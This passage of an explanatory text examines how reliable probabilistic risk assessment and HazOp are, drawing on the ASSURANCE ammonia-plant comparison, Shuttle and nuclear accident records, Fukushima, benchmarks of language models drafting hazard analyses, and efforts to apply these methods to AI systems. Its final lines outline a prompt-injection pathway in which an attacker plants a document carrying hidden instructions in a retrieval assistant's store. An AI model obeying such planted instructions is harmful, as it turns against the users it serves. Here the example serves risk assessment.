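The European Commission organised the first large comparison for chemical plants. According to the Joint Research Centre's *1987 Programme Progress Report Industrial Hazards* (1988), 13 teams from industry, government, research institutes and consultancies signed up to analyse an ammonia store and its pipelines. Eleven took part between 1988 and 1990, and Aniello Amendola and colleagues published the results in 1992. Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou report in *ASSURANCE* (2000) that the teams' final results differed very widely and that the organisers could not trace the causes in enough detail.

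The ASSURANCE project (1998 to 2001) sought those causes. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes how seven teams analysed another ammonia store. It had a refrigerated 15,000-tonne tank, ten pressurised 100-tonne tanks, and connections to ships, trucks and a pipeline. The plant was real, but the organisers invented its surroundings to hide its identity. The teams visited it once and sent further questions through the organisers.

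Each team first searched for hazards in its own way. The teams then agreed on 11 accidents for all of them to analyse. Six teams calculated frequencies, and the seventh counted how many independent failures each accident would need. For some of these accidents, the table shows the highest of the six frequencies divided by the lowest.

| Accident | First results | After the teams adopted common assumptions |
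|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| 8-inch feed pipe breaks | 42 | 26 |
| Pressurised tank ruptures | 26 | 33 |
| Ship's tank ruptures | 248 | 248 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 615 |
| Truck's tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |

Much of the initial disagreement arose because the teams interpreted the task differently. For the 8-inch pipe, one team considered a 10-metre length and another 1,000 metres. For the 10-inch pipe, one team assumed the plant used it for 20 hours a year, while others assumed it was always in use. The organisers then fixed the pipe lengths, hours of use and number of deliveries, and the teams recalculated. This removed most of the disagreement about the 10-inch pipe.

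In Lauridsen and colleagues' figures, the spread for the accident involving the truck's tank grew from a factor of about 150 to about 3,100 in the second round, because one team raised its estimate more than 600-fold. This does not fit their description of the remaining spread as basically one to two orders of magnitude, with the truck's unloading arm as the exception.

A more detailed analysis can produce an outlier, as it did for the unloading arm. One team divided the accident into four causes: a mechanical break, accidental movement of the truck, a defective flange and a badly connected flange. It found failure data only for the first and had to guess the frequencies of the other three. These guesses made up most of the total, which was far higher than any other team's.

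Teams also chose different databases, or different numbers from the same database, and only some included valves and flanges. Lauridsen and colleagues call this "operational" uncertainty, meaning it comes from analysts' choices and working conditions rather than gaps in scientific knowledge. They also cite an earlier exercise on system reliability, in which each team's own error range was much narrower than the spread between the teams' best estimates. A planner who had hired only one of those teams would have greatly underestimated the uncertainty.

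### From frequencies to lines on a map

Local authorities use risk contours to decide where people may build. A contour joins the places where somebody who stayed outdoors all year would have the same chance of dying in an accident at the plant. To draw one, analysts need to know the consequences of each possible accident as well as its frequency.

For a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, five teams drew contours with average radii from 125 to 1,310 metres. For a risk of 1 in a million, which Dutch authorities used as the limit for new plants, the radii ran from 820 to 1,676 metres. If the contours were circles, a house 1,200 metres away would be too close according to two of the teams and acceptable according to the other three. For large accidents at a frequency of once in 100,000 years, the teams' estimates of the number of people affected ranged from 20 to 2,000, although the organisers had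 deliberately exaggerated the population near the plant.

Much of the disagreement about consequences arose because the teams interpreted "catastrophic rupture" differently. For the refrigerated tank, some teams assumed that the whole contents would escape at once. Others assumed that the inner tank would break but the concrete wall around it would hold the liquid, and one team assumed that 40% of the roof would fail. Lauridsen and colleagues judged that the definition of the scenario was the most important source of uncertainty in the final risk.

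A lack of scientific knowledge was a problem for a few accidents, such as a release of cold ammonia onto water. Some of the ammonia dissolves and some evaporates, and the teams' estimates of the share that evaporates ranged from 8% to 60%. Their estimates of how far a lethal concentration would reach in the least favourable weather ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres.

Researchers can test predictions of gas concentrations against field trials, but they cannot run a similar trial for an accident that happens once in a million years. ADMLC's *Jack Rabbit III* describes a comparison in which 21 groups modelled ammonia releases from field trials of the 1980s and 1990s. HSE (2022) reported that, in one family of models, some predictions matched the measurements well, but with outliers included, the predicted concentrations ranged over one to two orders of magnitude.

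### What the teams agreed on

Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues report in *EU Advances in identifying sources of uncertainty in risk analyses* that no two of the seven teams used the same method to find hazards, yet all of them found the most severe accidents.

In the first round, the six teams that calculated frequencies also ranked the accidents similarly. Four ranked the failure of the ship's unloading arm as the most likely, and all six put the rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely. The team that only counted barriers ranked the accidents in nearly the opposite order, with the truck's tank among the most likely and the ship's arm among the least likely, because it did not consider how often each barrier would fail.

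The agreement on ranking is encouraging but was not completely stable. After the recalculation, the team that had raised its figure for the truck's tank ranked that accident fourth most likely of the 11. The exercise was also harder than ordinary work in one way, because analysts can normally talk to a plant's staff whenever they need to.

Abrahamsson (2002), in *Uncertainty in Quantitative Risk Analysis*, explains why a comparison of calculated risks can be sound even when the totals are not. If an analyst uses the same data and models for two routes for a road, an error in them will affect both results in much the same way. Comparing road with rail is less reliable because the analyst needs different data and models. Abrahamsson considers it "fairly arbitrary" to compare a calculated total with a fixed limit without describing the uncertainties.

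### Two losses in 135 Space Shuttle flights

The Space Shuttle is a rare case in which engineers can compare calculated risks with a complete flight record. NASA flew it 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two shuttles with their crews, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that NASA managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 274 years and expected to lose only one. The managers' figure did not come from a PRA. NASA had moved away from numerical risk estimates years earlier and began to use PRA seriously for the shuttle only after the accident.

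In 1995 a PRA for NASA put the shuttle's risk at about 1 in 145 per flight. Near the end of the programme, NASA analysts applied their latest model to the shuttle as it had been on earlier flights and calculated a risk of about 1 in 12 for the first flight and 1 in 90 for the last ones. Estimates made at the time for the first flight had ranged from about 1 in 500 to 1 in 5,000.

The record itself gives two losses in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. To see how much this can tell us, suppose the risk p was the same on every flight. The chance of exactly two losses is then:

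P(two losses) = 9,045 × p² × (1 − p)¹³³

Here 9,045 is the number of ways to choose two flights out of 135.

| Risk per flight | Chance of exactly two losses |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 145 | 17% |
| 1 in 68 | 27% |
| 1 in 25 | 6% |

The managers' figure is therefore not credible, and 1 in 1,000 is very doubtful. But two losses would be unsurprising if the risk were 1 in 145, and not extraordinary if it were 1 in 25. With the Jeffreys prior, the 90% range for the risk is about 1 in 235 to 1 in 25.

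The range is wide because a small count depends heavily on chance. A count of rare events typically varies randomly by about the square root of the expected number. If NASA expected two losses, the variation would be about 1.4, or 70% of the expected number, compared with about 14, or 7%, if it expected 200.

The shuttle also changed between flights, so the assumption of a constant risk is wrong. If the risk had stayed at 1 in 12 per flight, about two losses would be expected in the first 25 flights. There was one, on the 25th. The chance of one loss or none at that risk is about 37%, so the record is compatible with the later estimate. This is weak support, because the analysts knew about both accidents and their causes when they built the model. The 1995 estimate is a fairer test because it came before Columbia. It looks reasonable, although the record would look much the same if the true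 risk had been three times higher.

### How critics received the Reactor Safety Study

The Reactor Safety Study, the American PRA of 1975, met a hostile reception partly because of how officials presented it. Dixy Lee Ray, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, told Congress that a major reactor accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind twice in draw poker. Bartel notes that people know poker odds far more precisely than anyone knew the odds of a meltdown.

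Engineers also found problems in the calculations. Erdmann, Fullwood and colleagues (1977), in *Probabilistic Safety Analysis*, a report for the electricity industry's research institute, examined how the draft grouped accidents by the size of the radioactive release. To allow for accidents in the wrong group, the study's analysts added 10% of each accident's probability to each neighbouring group and 1% to each of the next two, but subtracted nothing from the original group. Some accidents therefore counted for 122% of their probability, which made reactors look slightly more dangerous. Erdmann and colleagues also found that the study had no systematic procedure for finding shared causes of failure and did little to test how different assumptions would change its results.

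In 1977 Morris Udall, who chaired a committee of the House of Representatives, held hearings on the final report and asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to have independent experts write a new summary. The commission instead set up a technical review by seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis. They reported in September 1978, after a year's work.

The Lewis review praised the use of fault trees and event trees and recommended using them more in regulation. The reviewers could not tell whether the calculated probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study had understated its uncertainty. They doubted its weather model and evacuation assumptions, and found that it had not dealt properly with earthquakes, fires and human error. The NRC quotes their complaint that the executive summary had "soothing tones".

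In January 1979 the commission withdrew its support for the executive summary and told its staff not to use the absolute values of risk uncritically. A senior official later recalled a "chilling effect" on the staff.

Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and operators misread the situation and shut down pumps they needed. The Reactor Safety Study had not predicted that exact sequence, and neither of the two reactors it examined was of the same design. But it had identified small leaks and operator errors as important, and had predicted that the containment building would usually limit the harm, as it did here. The official inquiries called for more use of PRA, and the commission began new studies of fire, earthquakes and human error.

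The accident supported the study's account of what could go wrong much more than it supported its calculated frequencies, because a single meltdown is compatible with a wide range of frequencies.

### Counting damaged reactor cores

By the time of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, power reactors around the world had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. The draft of the Reactor Safety Study estimated about 6 core melts per 100,000 reactor-years, which gives an expected 0.87 core melts by then.

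Cores melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, at Chernobyl in 1986 and in three reactors at Fukushima. Whether this contradicts the study depends on how people count the meltdowns.

| What people count | Number | Chance of at least that many at the study's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reactors with melted cores | 5 | 0.2% |
| Separate accidents | 3 | 6% |
| Separate accidents, without Chernobyl | 2 | 22% |

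The first row treats the three Fukushima meltdowns as independent, although one tsunami caused them all. But a person living nearby would care that three reactors had failed. Chernobyl can fairly be left out because its Soviet design was unlike the American ones in the study, though critics can reply that defenders would find such a reason after any accident. Counting several smaller accidents, in which part of a core melted in an early reactor, would make the record look worse.

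Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis review, later judged the study's frequencies "more or less right". The accident record is compatible with that opinion, but also with a true frequency several times higher. With the Jeffreys prior, three accidents give a 90% range for the frequency of about one accident per 13,000 reactor-years to one per 2,100.

Regulators also study near misses, which they call precursors. For each one, analysts take the failures that happened as given and estimate the chance that core damage would have followed. They add up these chances and divide by the years of operation to estimate the frequency of core damage. In 1982, analysts who studied 169 precursors at American plants from 1969 to 1979 estimated a frequency between one in 590 and one in 220 a year. That was roughly 30 to 75 times the Reactor Safety Study's figure, but the industry disputed the calculation,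 and a few events, including Three Mile Island, accounted for most of the estimate.

Near misses provide more data than meltdowns, but they are not a fully independent test of PRA. Analysts need event trees to estimate how close each incident came to a meltdown, so a mistake in the trees would affect both the predicted accident frequency and the estimate used to check it.

### What Fukushima showed about external hazards

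In March 2011, an earthquake off Japan cut outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and the plant's emergency generators started as intended. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high reached the site. The plant's original defences were designed for a tsunami of about 3 metres, and later assessments had raised that height only to about 6 metres. Water flooded the generators and electrical panels, and three reactors lost their cooling.

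The Fukushima Daiichi plant had several generators, but most of the equipment stood low enough for a single tsunami to flood it. Japanese probabilistic risk assessments had concentrated on failures that start inside a plant, so the low accident frequencies they calculated left out tsunamis, the most important hazard at this site.

An omission of this kind can make the calculated total far too low, even if the figure for internal causes is accurate. Lochbaum's example reactor has a core damage frequency of 3.8 in 100,000 a year from internal causes. If a flood overwhelmed its safety equipment once in 1,000 years on average, the total would be about 27 times as high.

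The general danger was already known. In 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned for seven hours and affected more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety. Erdmann and colleagues pointed out in 1977 that an external event might affect several reactors at one site, which a PRA of a single reactor does not include. Bartel notes that American regulators analysed earthquakes and flooding in a 1990 study.

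The owner of the Fukushima plant also had a specific warning, because its engineers calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres there. The company did not build higher defences before the accident. A better PRA might have made the danger harder to dismiss, but it could not have protected the plant unless managers had acted on it.

### Can anyone validate a PRA?

Andrew Rae and colleagues, in *Fixing the cracks in the crystal ball* (2014), argue that people can seldom test the accuracy of a quantitative risk assessment directly, because the accidents are too rare. They therefore look at whether analysts avoid known flaws and whether another team could repeat the work. The ASSURANCE results show poor repeatability. For several accidents, specialist teams with the same documents calculated frequencies that differed by factors of hundreds or thousands, even after the organisers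 had settled the main assumptions.

In *Disowning Fukushima* (2014), the sociologist John Downer describes four defences that experts can use to protect their confidence in PRA after almost any accident: that the assessment was not really wrong, that the failed plant was different from others, that people broke the rules, and that engineers have since fixed the problem. Each may be true in a particular case, but if analysts can always choose one after the event, no accident can count against the method. This matters in the table of damaged cores, where leaving out Chernobyl raises the chance from 6% to 22%.

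George Apostolakis, a nuclear engineer and later a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, defends PRA on different grounds in *How Useful Is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (2004). He thinks regulators should never base a decision on the numbers alone. He values the method because analysts consider thousands of combinations of failures, find the ones that dominate the risk, and give engineers from different fields a common picture of the plant. He accepts that the models deal poorly with some things, including software and safety culture.

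Rae and Downer mainly attack the calculated totals, while Apostolakis mainly defends the search for ways a system can fail, so their arguments conflict less than they seem to. The Reactor Safety Study is good evidence for Apostolakis because it drew attention to small leaks before one destroyed a reactor. A 1990 study of the Space Shuttle's heat-resistant tiles by Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck also supports him. It found that about 15% of the tiles accounted for about 85% of the risk from tile failure, and it identified insulation falling from the fuel tank as one source of damage. In 2003 a piece of that insulation fatally damaged Columbia, although it hit a carbon panel on the edge of the wing, which the study had not covered.

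PRA's ranking of weaknesses leaves out any that are missing from the model, as happened at Fukushima. Nancy Leveson's objection that PRA rests on an incomplete picture of how accidents happen therefore applies to the ranking as much as to the total accident frequency.

The critics' case is strongest when a company uses a total to show that it meets a strict limit. The ASSURANCE results give little reason to trust a claim that a plant is just inside a target, because another competent team might put it well outside. The defenders have a stronger case when engineers use a PRA to choose between two designs of the same plant, provided that both designs face much the same hazards.

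Engineers can also check the parts of a PRA that concern common events. In the example plant, they predicted 0.3 losses of A's flow a year, or three in ten years. If they record eight, they should revise the model, because eight or more would happen only about 1% of the time if the prediction were right. They cannot check the target of 0.0001 explosions a year in this way. Even if the true frequency were ten times higher, the plant would have a 99% chance of running for ten years without an explosion.

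## Can language models do hazard analysis?

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can draft a HazOp worksheet in minutes. Engineers still have to check every row, because in published tests a large share of the entries were wrong. Older programs for automatic HazOp also left people a lot of output to sort through, though for different reasons.

The main motive for automation is cost. *HAZOPExpert* (Vaidhyanathan, Venkatasubramanian and Dyke, 1996) reported that a typical HazOp study took one to eight weeks at about $10,000 a week.

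### Programs that follow faults through a plant

Most of the older programs relied on fault propagation. Programmers described each type of equipment as a set of links between variables, such as the link between the flow into a tank and its level, which rises as the flow increases. The program joined these descriptions according to the plant drawing, then traced each deviation upstream to its causes and downstream to its consequences. In the example plant, such a program could trace a low level in tank A through pump A to a shortage of A in the reactor.

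Programs of this kind are thorough. HAZOPExpert examined 734 deviations in a refinery's water treatment plant, where a human team had considered 135. It found all 32 causes and all 32 consequences that the team had recorded, and followed some effects further downstream than a team easily could. But it could not apply the guide words REVERSE or OTHER THAN. On the worksheet for the line that carries A, three of the twelve entries came from those two guide words, including the entry for the wrong material in tank A.

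Thoroughness also produced far too much output. In *Computer Aided Hazard Identification*, Wakeman, Chung and colleagues compared their program AutoHAZID with the study that H. G. Lawley of ICI published in 1974. Lawley gave about two causes for each set of consequences, and AutoHAZID gave about ten. Where Lawley wrote that an isolation valve might be closed, the program listed every isolation valve on the line. It also repeated the same scenario under "more flow" and "more level". Some entries were wrong. The program did not consider what was in the pipes, so it reported blockages in lines that carried a clean fluid well above its freezing point.

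Wakeman and colleagues added filters that merged similar faults, removed repeats and rejected faults that the fluid made impossible. They judged that if only one scenario in twenty was new and interesting, reading the report would probably take more effort than it saved.

A later version, Hazid, analysed a small training plant in under 35 seconds (McCoy, Crawley and Chung, 2004, *An Expert User's Trial of the HAZID System for Computer-Aided HAZOP Emulation*). Preparing the drawing and entering the fluid data took about three hours, and the program had models for only a limited range of equipment.

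Taylor (2017), in *Automated HAZOP revisited*, reviewed more than 30 years of using automated HazOp methods and asked why they had not replaced manual studies. Combining the two had significantly improved the quality of HazOps, but the gain in efficiency was limited.

### How engineers use a language model

A language model's training text already contains a great deal about how equipment fails, so engineers don't have to describe by hand how each pump and valve can fail. The engineer gives the model a drawing or written description of the plant, the guide words and perhaps a few finished examples. The model then proposes deviations, causes, consequences and safeguards, which people or a second model check.

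In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, Liang and Sin (2026) split the work into several steps and generated about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes. They intend these as a first draft for experts. Checking the draft at two minutes per row would take an engineer almost seven hours.

Engineers can also use ordinary software to stop the model from skipping cases. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) does this for STPA, the method that looks for unsafe control actions. The tool creates an empty slot for each of the four ways a control action can be unsafe, and the model has to fill the slot or explain why it does not apply. For the order to stop pump B, one slot would cover giving the order too late. Automatic checks then look for vague wording, unverified references to standards and missing links between entries.

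The tool can also compare the analyses of several models. At first it reported total disagreement because the models had named the same controllers differently, so the researchers had to match entries by their wording instead. Agreement between models gives limited reassurance, because models trained on much the same text may share a mistake, just as two sensors of the same type may fail for the same reason.

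### How many of the proposed hazards are valid?

Early tests of ChatGPT found basic errors. In *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), an engineer uploaded the STPA handbook and asked ChatGPT for the hazards of a telecommunications satellite. None of the answers met the handbook's definition of a hazard. One was "Thermal Control System Malfunction", which is a fault in a component, whereas a hazard in STPA is a state of the whole system.

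Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, used ChatGPT to apply STPA to a car's automatic emergency brake and to a system that manages electricity demand. They concluded that ChatGPT might be too unreliable to use without human intervention, but that a carefully designed collaboration between people and ChatGPT might outperform human experts. Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out whole analyses alone and found weaknesses in both.

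Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of language models on HazOp in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*. They gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, LLAMA and Gemini the same piping and instrumentation diagram and the same prompt, then compared the resulting worksheets with one prepared by experts. All four models scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid.

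A worksheet can resemble a good one and still be wrong, because a small change in wording can reverse the physical effect it describes. "Pump A stops, so the level in tank A falls" looks much like a correct entry, but stopping the pump leaves more liquid in the tank. The safeguards the models suggested were also mostly procedures, which are usually weaker than a design change or an automatic trip.

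Worksheets cost as little as 1.1 cents each, so almost the whole cost of using a model is the engineers' time. At the validity rates Lee and colleagues found, engineers would read three to five scenarios for each valid one. That is better than Wakeman and colleagues' one in twenty, although a valid scenario may be one the team already has.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these percentages describe models that are now well behind the best.

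### SAFARI and the rating of risk

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with newer models in the car industry, using 3,000 cases collected from real engineering projects. All the cases concern one malfunction, in which a car produces drive force that nobody requested, but the road, weather, speed and traffic vary. Certified safety engineers wrote the reference answers.

The engineers had followed ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems. They rated each case for severity, exposure (how often the driving situation arises) and controllability (how easily the driver or others could avoid harm). A lookup table converts the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D, the most. Cases below A are rated QM, for "quality management", and have no special safety requirements.

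Wu and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 1,000 of the cases. They gave each model three worked examples before every answer. The models first described the hazard, and another language model scored their descriptions from 0 to 1 against the reference. With the examples alone, every model scored above 0.95 for naming the people at risk. The best score for describing the chain of events leading to harm was only 0.200.

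The descriptions were therefore plausible mainly in a general sense. Models often left out details that affect the danger, such as a bend or a slippery surface. Some low scores may be unfair, though. In one published example, the reference mentions a downhill road that is missing from the scenario printed beside it.

The models then rated the risk. Wu and colleagues measured the results with macro-F1, which gives rare categories the same weight as common ones. For each category, precision is the share of the model's answers in that category that are right, and recall is the share of the category's true cases that the model finds. The two combine as follows:

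F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of this score over all categories, and a perfect score is 1. Suppose 70 of 100 cases are QM and 10 each are A, B and C. A program that always answers QM is right 70% of the time, but its F1 is 0.82 for QM and zero for the other three, so its macro-F1 is only about 0.21. The low score is appropriate because the program never identifies a case that needs special safety requirements.

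GPT-5.5 had the best macro-F1 for the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), at 0.261, and chose the right level in 41.5% of cases. A program with a few fixed rules about speed, weather and road type scored 0.171, beating 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

Controllability caused the most trouble. In one case, a pedestrian or cyclist was crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that was already slowing down. The engineers judged this easy to control, which gave a level of B. The model rated it as the hardest kind to control, which raised the level to D.

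Underrating a risk can remove a safeguard, which is more serious than the money wasted by overrating one. When Wu and colleagues asked the models to write out their reasoning first, the models wrongly marked 41.0% of A, B and C cases as QM, up from 14.9%. Asking a model to explain its reasoning first therefore does not reliably make its ratings safer.

A good human score on SAFARI is hard to estimate because Wu and colleagues do not report one. Two engineers reviewed each case and agreed about 90% of the time before a third engineer settled the rest, but they had trained together and were checking existing answers. The two British defence contractors, who worked independently, disagreed about the severity of a third of their shared hazards. An engineer working alone might therefore fall well short of a perfect score.

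SAFARI also provides little evidence about the best models of late 2026, which came out after the ones it tested. Stronger models may well do better. When Tetteh and colleagues had their tool analyse its own design, a pair of models that included Claude Opus 4.8 recovered all eight rules the researchers had derived for governing such tools, while a weaker pair recovered three. However, the test searched the output for known phrases and did not measure whether the models had found real hazards in a plant or a car.

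### Does an AI draft narrow what engineers look for?

An incomplete draft does little harm if the engineers who review it find what is missing. Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that the draft itself makes them less likely to do so. Siddique describes four effects and gives the fraction of the engineer's ability that remains under each.

| Effect | What happens | Assumed fraction |
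|---|---|---|
| Framing | Engineers think in the draft's categories and overlook other kinds of hazard | 0.8 |
| Attention | They spend most of their time checking entries and little searching for new ones | 0.3 |
| Confidence | They discard some of their own findings because the AI did not list them | 0.7 |
| Time | Managers shorten the study because the draft took only minutes | 0.6 |

Suppose an engineer working alone would find 85% of the safety issues and the AI finds 65%. Siddique multiplies the four fractions by the engineer's 85% to get the chance that the engineer finds an issue the AI missed:

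0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.85 ≈ 0.086

The AI and the engineer together then find:

0.65 + (0.35 × 0.086) ≈ 0.68

The engineer would have done much better without the draft. Siddique's formula gives 90% if the engineer searches first and then asks the AI for gaps, and 88% if three engineers and the AI work independently and combine their lists.

These figures are theoretical, because Siddique chose the fractions as illustrations and acknowledges that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. Psychologists have documented that people generally tend to rely too much on automated advice. Siddique also cites a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance reduced performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. The consultants were not analysing hazards, so the experiment makes the argument plausible but does not show how large the effect would be in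 a HazOp.

The comparisons are also biased towards some arrangements. The formula for independent work gives 84% with one engineer instead of three, and with three engineers the AI adds less than 0.2 percentage points. The 90% figure for searching first does not account for time pressure, although Siddique says it applies there too. If time pressure cut the engineer's own share of findings by 15%, the total would fall to 81%, which is worse than working without AI.

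In the formula, the result depends on how capable the AI is as well as how people use it, although Siddique concludes that only the use matters. An AI that found more than about 84% of the issues would make even the draft-first arrangement better than the engineer alone. (Siddique gives this threshold as 74%, which does not match the formula.) The order of work may therefore matter less as models improve, but a team would need evidence that its model had passed the threshold on similar systems.

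Older aids, by contrast, seem to have helped analysts. Taylor found that automated and manual HazOp together gave better results than manual HazOp alone. The Danish distillation team also recorded more disturbances once its worksheet listed common causes, although practice may explain part of the increase. McCoy and colleagues noticed that following Hazid's reasoning could lead an engineer to recognise a different hazard. But Hazid's developers ran that trial with only one expert, and none of these aids wrote fluent paragraphs that a tired reviewer might accept without thinking.

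Siddique calls for controlled studies in which safety engineers analyse hazards under each arrangement. Until those are done, it seems sensible for a team to finish its own search before looking at the model's list, and to have as much time for that search as it would without AI. The example plant's team could complete its worksheets and then ask a model what was missing. A fault-propagation program would help little with stirring, because the drawing does not show it. A language model might still list the failure of A and B to mix, a familiar problem in other reactors, and the team could decide in a few minutes whether it mattered.

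## Can HazOp and probabilistic risk assessment be applied to AI systems?

Engineers can also apply these methods to an AI system itself. How well they work depends mainly on whether anyone can state what the system should do. A detector that helps an underwater robot recognise pipelines has one job, so a HazOp team can write down its design intent and look for deviations from it. A general-purpose model may write a poem for one user and a computer program for the next, and its developer cannot list its uses in advance.

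### A learned detector inside a machine

Developers train a learned detector on examples, such as photographs that people have labelled "pipe" or "docking cage", instead of writing its rules themselves. No reviewer can read the resulting program to see how it tells the two apart, so a team that examined only the finished machine would record that the detector may be wrong but learn little about why.

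Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, therefore extended HazOp to the way people build the detector. Their method, HILLS, has three levels:

- At the system level, the team examines sensors, data links and other components much as in an ordinary HazOp.
- At the lifecycle level, it examines the steps of development, such as collecting data, labelling it and choosing the training settings.
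- At the inner level, it examines the layers of the trained network, or groups of layers if the network is large.

Some guide words take on new meanings. LESS can mean too little data, and PART OF can mean an incomplete definition or setting. Qi and colleagues also added guide words, including WRONG, INVALID and PERTURBED, which means that an attacker has altered the data.

Qi and colleagues tried HILLS on a robot submarine that finds and enters a dock. In the same research project, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, studied a robot that inspects underwater pipelines and cables. The table shows the guide word WRONG applied at each level. The system entry comes from Dong and colleagues, and the other two come from Qi and colleagues.

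| Level and item | Deviation and possible cause | Consequence | Suggested action |
|---|---|---|---|
| System: data from the detector to the path planner | Wrong value, because the detector misclassifies an object | Erratic navigation, unsafe distance, collision or failed inspection | Add acoustic guidance; set a minimum reliability for critical objects; keep the maximum safe distance when uncertain |
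| Lifecycle: labelling | Wrong label, because a person makes a mistake | Low prediction accuracy | Check the labels against the true objects |
| Inner: feature extraction | Wrong extraction, because of an unsuitable training setting | Wrong outputs | Use explanation tools to locate the fault |

The lifecycle level seems the most useful addition, because labelling is a human task with a clear intent. The inner level is weaker because nobody designed a particular layer to do a stated job, so the team has little to compare the layer's behaviour with. One entry lists too few layers as the cause of imprecise feature extraction and adding more as the recommended fix, which is general advice about neural networks.

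Linking the levels is also difficult. Qi and colleagues suggest looking for a causal connection wherever the same guide word appears at two levels, but acknowledge that this fails when experts describe one problem in different words. They demonstrated HILLS on one robot and did not measure how many hazards it finds that an ordinary HazOp would miss.

### How reliable must the detector be?

Dong and colleagues connected the HazOp worksheet to a reliability target in five steps:

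1. The HazOp team identifies misclassification as a cause of danger.
2. Analysts write out the chain of events from a misclassified object to a robot that comes too close to it.
3. They join such chains with AND and OR gates to make a fault tree.
4. They choose a tolerable probability for the accident and work down the tree to find how often the detector may be wrong.
5. They estimate how often it is wrong, and developers retrain it if the figure is too high.

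For step 4, Dong and colleagues suggest requiring the robot to match human divers or remote operators, but warn that records of human performance may be lacking. For step 5, they estimate the probability that the detector misclassifies a random input. They divide the possible inputs into small regions and weight each by how often the robot will meet it:

P(misclassification) = Σ (share of inputs in region i) × (chance of error in region i)

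Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector is wrong on 0.1% of images from clear water and 5% from murky water. If 90% of its images are clear, its overall error rate is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059. In a harbour where half the images are murky, the same detector has an error rate of 0.0255, more than four times as high.

Dong and colleagues estimate the error within a region by testing many slightly altered versions of an image, because a small change can make a learned detector give a different answer. Developers can train a detector to resist such changes, but for a wheeled robot that recognised traffic signs, this training cut average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues warn that it may also have harmed overall reliability.

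Their estimate assumes that the collected images represent real operating conditions and that successive inputs are independent. Independence is doubtful for a camera, since a robot approaching a pipe takes many nearly identical pictures and may misread them all. The method also covers only classification, not whether the detector locates and tracks an object correctly. The team ran the underwater tests in a simulator, but also tested the wheeled robot physically and applied the method to a healthcare case.

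These studies show that engineers can take a learned component through every step from HazOp to a reliability target, but not that the process is ready for routine use. In 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby still listed new hazard analysis methods for AI among their research priorities.

### A model with no fixed purpose

A PRA of the example plant starts from failures that analysts can name, such as pump A stopping. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) object in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that classical PRA needs failure modes specified in advance, whereas large language models work in open-ended settings. A model also has no separate parts whose failure rates an analyst can look up, and its developer may change its behaviour by training it further. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) compare the task in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* to modelling a control system that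 could rewrite its own logic while running.

HazOp has a similar problem. If the design intent is "give the user a helpful answer", the guide word OTHER THAN covers every possible bad answer. Some harm also comes from a model doing exactly what a user asked, such as writing malicious software for a criminal. The developer can add "refuse dangerous requests" to the intent, but then has to decide which requests are dangerous.

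The objection is partly one of degree. Nobody could list every reactor accident either, which is why Kaplan and Garrick, who defined risk as a set of scenarios, added a category called "other". But a reactor stays in one place and does one job, so this category is likely to be much larger for a general-purpose model, and it may grow whenever the model improves or users find a new application.

### Hazards by aspect, with bands instead of failure rates

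Wisakanto and colleagues try to make the search systematic without a parts list. They index hazards by four kinds of "aspect":

- capabilities, such as planning
- domain knowledge, such as biochemistry
- affordances, meaning the access and surroundings that let the system act, such as an internet connection
- impact domains, where harm occurs, such as public infrastructure or a person's privacy

Assessors take one aspect at a time, imagine it at the highest level plausible for the system, and hold the others fixed. They then ask what new harm becomes possible, including harm from the system succeeding at something dangerous as well as harm from its mistakes. In a more detailed assessment, they also look for dangerous combinations of aspects. For instance, cybersecurity knowledge matters more in a system with privileged access to a network.

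For each hazard, assessors trace a pathway. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of an assistant that answers questions from a store of documents:

1. The assistant can add outside documents to its store.
2. An attacker supplies one that contains hidden instructions.
3. The assistant retrieves it while answering an ordinary question.
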